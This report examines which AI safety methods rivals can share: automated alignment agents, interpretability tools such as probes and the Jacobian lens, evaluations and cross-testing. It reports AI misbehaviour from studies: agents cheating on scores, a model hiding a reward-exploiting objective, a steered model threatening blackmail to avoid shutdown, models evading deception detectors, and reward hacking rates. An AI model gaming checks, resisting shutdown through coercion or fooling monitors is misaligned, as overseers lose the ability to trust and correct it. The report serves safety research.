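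A sender could share the methods from this process without sharing the agents. The rules forbade the agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and 74% of their methods built training data from the answers of the model being repaired. A recipient therefore doesn't need Claude to apply them. The agents had to write up each method before seeing its result, and an automated monitor rejected write-ups that omitted a detail needed to reproduce the method, so the methods depend much less on tacit knowledge. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

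The fixes reveal little about Claude, because the agents developed them on openly available models from other companies, including Alibaba's Qwen. American and Russian weapons scientists used a similar approach when they demonstrated techniques on a joint project instead of on their own warheads. The fixes also tended to make models slightly worse at following instructions, so they pass every test except removal fairly comfortably. However, the loss of performance may discourage recipients.

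The agents themselves are among the hardest things for a developer to share without sharing capability. A model that can devise training methods to raise a safety score can also be used to raise a programming score, so sharing it means sharing a leading AI system. The developer with the most capable model may therefore also become the best source of safety methods, which would give weaker rivals more reason to want its help.

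The size of that advantage is unclear. In another experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8, which ranks slightly higher on an index of general capability. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples. The early version had already had some alignment training, and the score covered only the ten failures, so this is far from a replacement for the full process. But it suggests that a rival slightly behind the leader could produce many of these fixes itself, in which case sharing them would mainly save the rival time.

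The agents also depended on published research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. Without the initial literature review, the best result fell from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible improvement, though the researchers ran each version only once. If this holds up, publishing alignment research also helps every rival that can run automated researchers.

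A recipient would have reason to check what it was given, because the researchers detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheats resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance, but some disguised forbidden training data. None of the 39 became a reported method. The ten failures are also comparatively easy to police because public tests exist for them.

Other parts of alignment research lack such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automating research on these parts could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither humans nor AI systems notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research. The developer would then be confident in a system it had failed to align. If it had shared the method in good faith, its rival would have the same false confidence, and neither could rely on the other to discover the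 mistake.

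## Interpretability tools

Interpretability tools inspect a model without changing it, so they look easier to share than RLHF, which is a training method. It is harder to tell whether a rival could use the tools, or what they reveal, to build a better model. Researchers have argued about this since at least 2023.

### How the tools work

A language model stores its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. Each layer takes in a list, adds to its values and passes it on. Individual numbers rarely mean much, so researchers look for directions, which are combinations of numbers that correlate with a concept such as "French" or "false".

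A linear probe looks for one such direction. A researcher collects activations from labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and fits a weight for each number. For a new activation *h*, with weights *w* and a constant *b*,

chance that the label applies = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

where *w*·*h* means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. If *h* is (2, −1), *w* is (1.5, 0.5) and *b* is −1, the total is 1.5 and the chance is about 0.82. Probes are cheap, but each one measures a single concept that the researcher chose in advance. A probe may also pick up information that the model encodes but never uses, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

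A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. If *x* is the activation, *x̂* the reconstruction and *f*ᵢ the strength of feature *i*, training minimises

loss = Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |*f*ᵢ|

The squared differences are the reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

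Suppose the activation is (3, 4), λ is 0.5, and the dictionary contains feature A = (1, 0), feature B = (0, 1) and feature C = (0.6, 0.8).

| Strengths of A, B, C | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0, 0, 4.75 | (2.85, 3.8) | 0.0625 | 2.375 | 2.4375 |

Using C alone gives a lower loss than combining A and B, although both reconstruct the activation perfectly. The loss is lowest when the reconstruction is slightly wrong, because the penalty pushes the strengths down. Training a dictionary for a large model is expensive, and someone still has to work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most.

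Circuit tracing estimates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer for a single prompt, and draws the result as a diagram called an attribution graph. If a feature has strength 2 and each unit of it raises a later feature by 0.4, its contribution is 0.8. Each graph explains one answer to one prompt, and the model may reach a similar answer to another prompt by a different path.

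In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that needs less compute. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change in that layer's activations alters the model's final activations, and averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix per layer, which is used to turn any activation from that layer into a ranked list of words.

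In one demonstration, Claude had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens's list of words included "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. The lens can detect only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

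Such tools can reveal things that don't appear in a model's answers. The researchers applied the lens to a model that colleagues had trained to exploit biases in the reward models used for RLHF and to conceal that it was doing so. "Reward" or "bias" appeared in the readings even when the model was asked unrelated questions such as 17 times 23, and neither word appeared for a version without the hidden objective. But an auditor of a rival's model would not know which words to look for, as the researchers did.

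### What the sender would hand over

A sender could share the code for a tool, a dictionary it has already trained, or findings about how models work. All the tools read a model's activations, so whoever uses them must be able to run that model's weights. A customer who receives only text from a company's servers therefore can't use them, but a rival can use them on its own model without the sender's weights.

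Code is the easiest thing to share. Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens. The company's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) links to a demonstration on openly available models, built with Neuronpedia, a website for exploring what models compute. Outsiders were soon able to use the method. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, for instance, reproduces a small example on an open model.

A dictionary is trained on one model's activations, and a different model arranges its concepts along different directions. A rival without the weights of the sender's secret model would therefore have little use for that model's dictionary, but could still learn something from the labelled features about what the model represents. The sender can avoid this problem by training the dictionary on an open model, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models.

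Anyone can read an interpretability finding without having the model's weights, but the finding may be wrong. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, the field has no standard way to audit its experiments. The paper cites two others that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly right, but their methods differed too much to compare directly. A recipient might therefore have to repeat the experiments on its own model before relying on a finding.

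### The hungry hippos

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. They argued that this operation accounts for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Other researchers soon used the finding to design new architectures, and this is the best-known case of interpretability contributing to capability.

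Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare every word in a text with every other. A text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. State space models keep a running summary instead, so the computation they need grows almost in proportion to the text's length, but they were worse at predicting text. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used two toy tasks to find out why.

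In the induction head task, a model reads a sequence of 30 symbols and has to recall the one that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", then is given "a" again and has to answer 2. Existing state space models did badly at both tasks, so researchers designed a layer, H3, to do them. One part stores recent symbols, another holds information for the rest of the sequence, and multiplications between them let the model compare symbols.

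| Model | Induction head task (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, and a hybrid of H3 and two attention layers beat the transformer with a perplexity of 19.6. But Gated State Spaces, which had failed the toy tasks, reached 19.8 when combined with two attention layers. Most of the hybrid's advantage therefore did not depend on the layer inspired by the interpretability work. The team scaled its hybrids up to 2.7 billion parameters, and they still predicted text better than transformers of the same size.

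In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues made the toy tasks harder, for example by enlarging the vocabulary, and used them to choose a design without attention. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation. On sequences of 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words), its central operation ran 100 times faster than an optimised version of attention.

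Both papers credit interpretability, but it helped the designers decide what their models should be able to do more than how to build them. The induction-head work gave them reason to believe that a model that failed the toy tasks would also struggle with real text. H3's multiplications came from an earlier technique called linear attention, and its training speed came from a new algorithm for the hardware.

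The effect on later models looks modest. Dao went on to co-write Mamba (2023), which simplifies the H3 design, and companies including Nvidia have released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. The ideas have therefore lasted longer than sceptics expected in 2023. But no public evidence shows that the most capable models depend on them, and Gurnee and colleagues still describe large language models as transformers. Leading companies keep many design details secret, so outsiders can't rule out a larger influence.

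Interpretability can be credited with more improvements if it is defined broadly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites studies of unusually large activations and of "attention sinks", positions that draw much of a model's attention whatever they contain. It argues that this work led to many fundamental improvements, though it concedes that the analyses were often informal. If such analyses count as interpretability, so does much ordinary debugging, which a sender could hardly withhold from a competent rival.

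### Training on what the tools find

A probe can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The interpretability company Goodfire tried this on false claims made by Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Checking facts usually takes an expert or a model that searches the web, which is too slow and expensive for every training attempt. In *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire had Google's Gemini 2.5 check a set of claims once, then trained probes to predict its judgments from Gemma's activations.

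The probes picked out doubtful claims, Gemma corrected or withdrew them, and other probes scored the corrections. About 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini as the judge throughout.

On 999 prompts held back from training, the complete system reduced false claims by 58% without lowering scores on standard benchmarks. Only about 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims before any correction. Another 35 came from correcting errors early, so that later claims did not build on them, and the corrections themselves accounted for most of the rest. Inserting corrections as Gemma wrote achieved about 25 of the 35 points without the new training.

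A model that makes fewer false claims is both safer and a better product. The full *Features as Rewards* paper (2026) presents the method as a way to train models on open-ended tasks in general, whenever their activations carry a usable signal. A rival that learned it could apply it to any skill that takes a lot of work to grade, so this use of probes fails the knowledge test and probably the performance test.

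Many safety researchers also worry that such training will ruin the tools, because the model may learn to produce clean readings while still misbehaving. OpenAI hides the chain of thought from its graders for the same reason. Goodfire tried to prevent this by running its probes on a frozen copy of Gemma, so that training could change the text but not the activations that the probes read. The probes still worked on the trained model. This is encouraging, but it is a company's own result on one small model, and false claims may be easier to train away than deliberate deception.

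*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studied models that could cheat on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into the code. Training against a deception detector sometimes produced an honest model and sometimes one that deceived in ways the detector missed, for example because the model's activations had changed.

Sharing an interpretability tool can make it less reliable even when the recipient gains no capability. If a developer shares its best deception detector, the recipient can train a model against it, perhaps with good intentions, until the detector reports no deception whether or not the model is deceptive. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, called this "leaking the alignment test set" and advised keeping some tests in reserve.

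Gurnee and colleagues found a way to use interpretability in training without rewarding the model for clean readings. Their experiments suggested that a model reasons silently with the same internal patterns it uses to talk about its reasoning. If so, changing what it would say when asked to reflect should also change how it acts when nobody asks. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 at a random point in each of 10,000 tasks and asked it about the principles at stake. They then trained the model only on written answers, which drew on Anthropic's published constitution.

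The model became more honest in tests that never asked it to reflect. In one test, where an agent had invented a software bug and then had to report on its work, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 is outright lying. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honest", the score rose to 0.22, which suggests that the training worked largely through those patterns.

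This method looks easier to separate from capability than Goodfire's, because the training material is about ethics and the recipient can write it with its own model. But the researchers describe it as a general-purpose way to shape a model's internal processing, and compare it to earlier work in which training on written reasoning made models better at solving problems without writing anything down. A rival could replace the ethical reflections with advice on strategy and test whether its model got better at planning.

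### Steering, editing and compressing

The swap of "spider" for "ant" is an example of steering, which alters a model's behaviour by changing its activations while it runs. Editing makes a lasting change to the weights. Both methods could remove a dangerous behaviour without retraining the whole model, but they could also fix faults unrelated to safety. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* discusses a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. OpenAI's testers had felt before its release that something was off, and Goodfire argues that better debugging tools might have let them find the cause. A developer could use the same tools to find out why a model is bad at chemistry.

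Steering can also make a model less safe. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and it never did. But its activations contained patterns for "fake" and "fictional", and when researchers suppressed these, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Someone with a model's weights could use knowledge of such patterns to make it behave worse.

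Knowing what each part of a model does might eventually show developers how to make it smaller and cheaper. When the same researchers suppressed the patterns that the Jacobian lens picks out most strongly, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. This result suggests where a designer of a small model for routine work might look for savings, although the experiment was not an attempt at compression, and suppressing patterns in a running model doesn't save any computation.

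### The argument over publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their essay while researchers were worrying about H3. They found that two recent papers on capability cited the induction-head work as a core motivation, and the researchers who wrote them confirmed that it was. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of few other cases, and they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable.

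They still did not take this as a reason to publish everything. They thought interpretability would probably help capability about as much as it helped alignment, so the lack of harm might just mean the tools were not yet much use for either. They also expected a few findings to account for most of the effect, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

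They proposed differential publishing, in which researchers show risky work to a small trusted circle first and publish the rest widely. They rated foundational insights as the riskiest, because these could change how developers design or train models. Detection methods such as probes seemed less risky, and another example of a known kind of circuit seemed hardly risky. The H3 case fits this ranking, since the induction-head work was a general claim about how models learn from their prompts.

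The researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted disagreed about whether understanding models can help alignment without also helping capability. One, identified only as Lucius, thought that proper alignment might require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone who could do that could probably design far better models. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post compared the problem to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for bombs and reactors. Stephen Casper replied in effect that techniques that make models more interpretable usually make them less capable. Both sides could be right, because a constraint that makes a model easier to interpret can lower its performance, while researchers use what they learn from it to improve the next model.

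Another commenter argued that a finding useful to both fields speeds up interpretability proportionally more, because fewer people work on it. If 100 people work on interpretability and 10,000 on capability, for example, a finding that saves each field ten researcher-years gives interpretability a tenth of a year's progress and capability a thousandth (the numbers are invented). The argument assumes that the finding saves both fields a similar amount of work. Opponents replied that capability gains are easier to find and attract more money and attention, so the capability field would get more out of each finding. One of them admired Anthropic's work on circuits in transformers but still thought that publishing it had been "pretty harmful", citing Hyena as an example.

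Secrecy also has drawbacks, especially for code, which improves because thousands of users report faults and add features. A writer quoted in the comments said he would accept capability arriving six months sooner over five years if it meant everyone could easily look inside their models. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, also opposed secrecy and thought that what researchers choose to work on matters more than whether they publish it. He argued that work that would do harm if published was probably not worth doing.

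Nate Soares preferred a large community that shared its findings freely among its members, kept them from everyone else, and promised not to use them to advance capability. That might suit researchers at several friendly companies, but it is hard to extend to a rival state, because nobody could easily check whether the state kept its promise.

Since then, much of the field has kept publishing. The 2025 survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, has authors from universities, non-profit organisations and two direct competitors, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2026 Anthropic published both the Jacobian lens and the training method based on it. This openness is evidence that companies expect to gain more than they lose, but the gains include recruits and a good reputation, so it doesn't prove that they think this work can be separated from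 capability.

### Code, dictionaries and findings compared

| What the sender shares | Performance: adds capability? | Knowledge: helps build stronger systems? | Exposure: reveals the sender's design? | Transfer: possible without close contact? | Removal: can the owner take it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for reading activations | No, unless used for training or steering | Some, by speeding up experiments | Little | Yes | Yes |
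| Dictionary for the sender's secret model | No | Little | Yes | Yes, but of little use without the weights | Yes |
| Dictionary for an open model | No | Little | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Findings | No, until someone applies them | Sometimes a lot | Depends on the model studied | Mostly | Yes, unless built into a later model |

Interpretability code does well on every test as long as the recipient uses it only to read activations. The sender can't ensure this, because the recipient can use the same probe to monitor a model or to supply a reward in training. But Goodfire and others have already published methods for training on such signals, so withholding a basic probe would deny a capable rival very little.

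The two kinds of dictionary differ mainly in how much they reveal. An open model can serve the same purpose as the joint projects between American and Russian weapons scientists, because both sides can examine the same weights without describing their best systems. But what they learn may not hold for the larger models that each side keeps secret.

Findings are the hardest to judge because their effect on capability depends on what others do with them. The useful part of the induction-head work for H3's designers was the simple idea that a good language model needs to recall and compare earlier words. Anyone could learn that without contact with Anthropic's engineers, and Anthropic could not have taken it back. A finding about a particular model carries a different risk. A thief who had stolen Claude's weights could use the blackmail result to work out which patterns to suppress, but the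 result is of little use to a rival that has only its own model.

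## Evaluations of dangerous capabilities and behaviour

An evaluation includes a choice of which dangers to look for, tasks that represent them, and methods for getting a model to do its best. A rival gains no capability just by running the evaluation, but it can gain a good deal by putting each of these parts to other uses. A sender that decides whether to share the evaluation as a whole, rather than part by part, will therefore either give away too much or withhold parts it could safely share.

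### One test in six layers

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help a small criminal gang break into a company's computers. Its engineers build 30 simulated company networks, isolated from the internet, and hide a secret phrase in each. They give the model ordinary software tools and ask it to find the phrases. The engineers base the tasks on a threat model, their account of who might do harm and how.

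| Layer | In this test | What a rival would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The program that starts the networks, passes messages to the model and keeps a log | Some engineering time |
| Tasks | The 30 networks | Practice material, and any secret flaws the engineers built in |
| Scoring rule | One point for each phrase found | Little alone, but an automatic reward for training if it also has the tasks |
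| Elicitation | The instructions, tools, memory and number of attempts | Better performance from its own models, on this and other work |
| Threat model | The reasons for pairing this kind of gang with this kind of network | The government's view of where its own companies are weak |
| Results | The model found 12 of the 30 phrases | An estimate of how good the sender's model is |

How much a layer reveals depends on what the engineers put in it. A foreign hacker learns nothing from the tasks if the simulated networks have flaws that security experts have known about for years, but sharing a task that includes a flaw only the government knows about would reveal that flaw.

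The engineers might also award points for each stage of the break-in, which would let them learn more about a model that never finds a phrase. Partial credit would make the test more useful for training too, because a model can learn from it even when every attempt fails.

Elicitation includes choices as simple as how many attempts to allow. If a model finds a phrase with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

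chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 10% of the time will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. An attacker may need to break in only once, so a tester who allowed a single attempt would underestimate the danger. Every competent rival knows about repeated sampling, but other elicitation methods are less obvious and more valuable.

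A biology test has the same six layers, but more of the danger is in the tasks. The answer key to a hard question about making a pathogen may contain the knowledge the government wants to keep from people.

### Inspect

Testing software is the easiest part of an evaluation to share. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released its testing framework, Inspect, for free in May 2024. Developers in China can download the code as easily as those in London, and Ecosyste.ms' *Inspect* lists it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it.

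A test in UK AISI's *Inspect* has three main components, according to its documentation. A dataset holds the questions, with correct answers or guidance for marking. A solver puts each question to the model, perhaps with extra instructions or tools, and a scorer marks the result. In the documentation's sample test, the model reads short stories in which people move boots and sweaters, and has to say where an object was or where somebody will look for it. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its answer. A model also does the marking. For riskier tests, Inspect can run model-written code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it should do no damage.

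UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that more than 240 people have contributed to the Inspect program and that a companion library contains over 200 ready-made evaluations. The library had only dozens when Allaire introduced it in *Announcing Inspect Evals*. Other government bodies also use Inspect, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has built its own testing platform on it.

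Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave up its own framework for Inspect after a three-month trial. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the company said it expected to lose some control over design and perhaps spend weeks moving its old tests across. But converting tests for partners who used other software had been painful, and it hoped a common framework would end this. A shared framework reveals almost nothing by itself, but it makes every other layer of an evaluation easier to share, including tasks that the sender might not want a rival to have.

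Bucknall and colleagues think frameworks like Inspect probably don't expose sensitive information. They accept that general research software might also help capability work, but expect the effect to be small because so much of this software already exists. The solver is the most sensitive component because it contains the elicitation techniques. Inspect comes with widely known solvers, and a developer can write better ones as a separate package. A sender could therefore publish the framework and keep its best solvers private, much as M-Systems did with its driver.

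AISI's Engineering Playbook goes further than Inspect by explaining how to isolate dangerous tests, control access to outside models, set up researchers' machines and run the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. AISI says teams rarely document this work and tend to develop it from scratch, so the playbook puts much tacit knowledge in writing. The supercomputer advice would help anyone run a large model for any purpose, which makes the playbook's safety content slightly harder to separate from capability than Inspect's.

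### Tests as training targets

Developers can use a hard test as a target when improving their models, which Bucknall and colleagues call benchmark-chasing. They warn that a numerical test of a dangerous ability could guide someone trying to build a model with that ability. For example, a state that wanted an AI system for breaking into networks could train a model on the 30 simulated networks, check its score each week and keep the changes that raised it.

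Companies already use harmless tests in this way. ARC-AGI-3, which measures capability rather than safety, is a benchmark of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the staff's surprise when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had published an analysis of an earlier OpenAI model's failures, which prompted the staff to study the new model's attempts. They found that the testing software was discarding the model's reasoning after every move. The public test and ARC Prize's analysis had shown OpenAI where to look for a better score.

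ARC Prize lets anyone play 25 of its games, but its main scores come from a "semi-private" set that it does not post. A sender could do the same with a dangerous test by giving a rival the software, the scoring rule and a few mild sample tasks while keeping the real tasks private. The rival would then have to let the sender run the test or write equivalent tasks itself.

Even if the tasks are kept off the internet, a company that runs the tested model on its own servers could record them, because every question passes through those servers. A tester can ask the company to promise not to record the questions, or use technical protection. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private, though a rival state would have to trust whoever built the environment.

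Bucknall and colleagues note that benchmark-chasing might be welcome when the benchmark is a safety test. If a rival trains its models to score well on an honesty test and they become more honest, the sender has what it wanted. But the models may only learn to recognise the test. The same problem arises in interpretability research when a developer trains a model against a deception detector.

### What elicitation gives away

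A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, which tools it has and what it remembers during a task. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for OpenAI's new model with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

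| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with no change to its weights, and the better run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

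Teaching a rival to manage a model's memory well would give the rival capability, because the same technique helps with any long task. Techniques for eliciting a model's abilities often end up in products. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a way to get better answers and is now part of the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

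OpenAI didn't keep its memory features secret. In July it told developers to switch them on, after they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI sells access to its models and earns more when customers get good results, so it had a commercial reason to publish. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims to have raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. This figure is self-reported and may not come from the same games. If it is accurate, elicitation methods can transfer between competitors' models quite easily.

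Withholding elicitation methods can make a safety test misleading. Suppose a government forbids the release of any model that scores above 50% on a test of dangerous skills, and a model's scores on that test match Astra's at medium effort. The model would be released if it were tested with the Standard harness, where it scores 38.6%, but not with the other harness, where it scores 98.4%. A rival that received the tasks without good elicitation could honestly conclude that a dangerous model was safe. Elicitation is therefore the part of the evaluation that the sender has most reason to withhold, even though the test may not work without it.

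General advice can avoid some of this conflict. OpenAI recommends testing models with the same settings that its own products use. A sender could share that rule and leave the techniques to the recipient, which knows its own models best. The rule would not help a recipient whose products make poor use of its models, but that recipient's customers would also get less out of them, at least until somebody found a better harness.

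### What a test reveals about its makers

A rival can infer what a state is worried about from its test questions, even without the answers. If a state's cyber tests concentrate on one kind of water-pumping equipment, its own waterworks probably use that equipment. If its biology tests cover one obscure step in a process, its experts presumably think that step is what stops amateurs.

Some test makers publish a less sensitive version of their test. WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks, consists of questions about neighbouring topics that stand in for the dangerous knowledge, and its makers removed sensitive material before releasing it. The published test is safer to share but measures the danger less directly. Governments seldom describe the weapons-related tests of AI models that they keep secret, so there is little public evidence of how much they withhold.

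Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) say in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that companies do much of their work on alignment evaluation internally and publish it late or never. Bowman and colleagues regret this because developers then miss problems that others have already found.

Governments may cooperate on AI safety partly to learn about each other. Former American officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that talks on AI safety give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can expect to learn similar things about the United States. The questions experts ask may reveal enough, even if neither side hands over a test.

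Evaluation results can expose trade secrets of the company that owns the tested model. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes negotiations in October 2026 between AI companies and the outside evaluators who would work inside them. According to people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared revealing trade secrets. Both companies disputed parts of that description. One source said that the information a company considers most valuable can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. In such cases, redacting the secret also removes some of the safety finding.

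### Capability and behaviour

The cyber test measures a capability, meaning what a model can do when it tries. Other evaluations measure behaviour, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice. They might test whether it lies to its supervisors or accesses computers without permission.

Behaviour tests look easier to share. They can take place in an imaginary office, and writing them requires no knowledge of weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say that tests for false or biased content, for example, require no sensitive information. Training a model to pass behaviour tests may also add little capability. In the *Safetywashing* study, more capable models were, if anything, more sycophantic.

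Some good behaviour has commercial value, however. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the assigned task, for example by tampering with the program that marks the work. The security startup Gray Swan tested models from competing companies across 25 scenarios. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Customers don't want a model that fakes working software, so a test that helped a rival reduce cheating would also help the rival sell a better product.

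Some evaluations test both capabilities and tendencies. Bowman and colleagues mostly studied tendencies such as sycophancy and self-preservation, but they also tested whether models could undermine safety tests and human oversight. A developer that rewarded success on those capability tests would be training its model in sabotage, so the tasks deserve the same caution as those in a cyber test.

Behaviour tests also become unreliable more easily than capability tests. If a model has seen the answers to a cyber test, testers can build a new network and check whether it can still break in. But a model that has learned to recognise honesty tests may behave well whenever it suspects one, and testers can't easily tell this from real honesty. Sharing the general design but withholding some scenarios reduces the problem, though testers gradually use up the withheld ones.

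The biggest difference between testing a model's capabilities and testing its behaviour is the access required. A tester can learn a lot about capabilities by giving the model tasks and marking the answers. The tester may need the model's private reasoning, earlier versions or training data to find out why it misbehaved, or whether it would misbehave unobserved. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, who may receive model checkpoints, source code and training data as their work requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models, including ones OpenAI has not released, covertly work against their developers.

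No company would give a competitor that much. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that even Anthropic's agreement with METR, which is not a competitor, excludes user data, legal data and information about model architecture. Supplying a behaviour test is therefore usually safer than supplying a capability test, but a thorough behaviour test can reveal far more about the model's owner. A rival state could avoid that exposure by running the test privately on its own models, but the sender would then have to take the rival's word for the results.

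Companies are also considering limits on evaluators. One proposal in the Reuters report would bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would presumably have to assign different staff to each.

### What rivals and allies have exchanged

In June and July 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. They used each other's ordinary paid APIs, and each company relaxed some external filters that would have blocked the tests. They showed each other their results before publishing them. Anthropic did not get the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it could not use tests that depend on that reasoning, and it put little weight on precise comparisons.

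Anthropic's main tool was an automated auditor, a version of Claude that invented situations and held long conversations with the model under test. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, helped with harmful requests more readily than it had expected. It judged OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned as its own models. OpenAI (2025) published the results of its tests on Claude the same day Anthropic published its findings. Both companies learned about faults in their own models without handing over weights, training methods or a complete set of tests. The exercise was possible because the models were already on sale, and neither company could use it to examine a model the other was still developing.

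OpenAI and Anthropic later discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for dangerous behaviour. The terms again excluded unreleased models, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that each company would also promise not to keep the other's data. The headline of the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, indicates only that they came close to a deal.

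Governments have shared more of the tests themselves, but mainly with friendly countries. A network of government AI institutes, founded in November 2024, has held several joint exercises. The second tested models in different languages (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the network has since taken a new name without the word "safety" and that Britain now coordinates it.

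The third exercise, described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, tested AI agents. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the European Commission. China did not take part, although Mandarin was one of the nine languages used. One group tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information with about 1,500 tasks. France and Kenya wrote some of them, and several countries translated the tasks and marked the answers. People disagreed with one AI judge about 23% of the time and with another about 28% of the time, and the judges were usually too lenient.

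The other group ran two public cybersecurity benchmarks on two open models. The institutes varied settings such as the number of attempts and the amount of text a model could use, then divided up the transcripts to read. Doubling the text limit produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the simulated computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the models may have looked less capable than they were.

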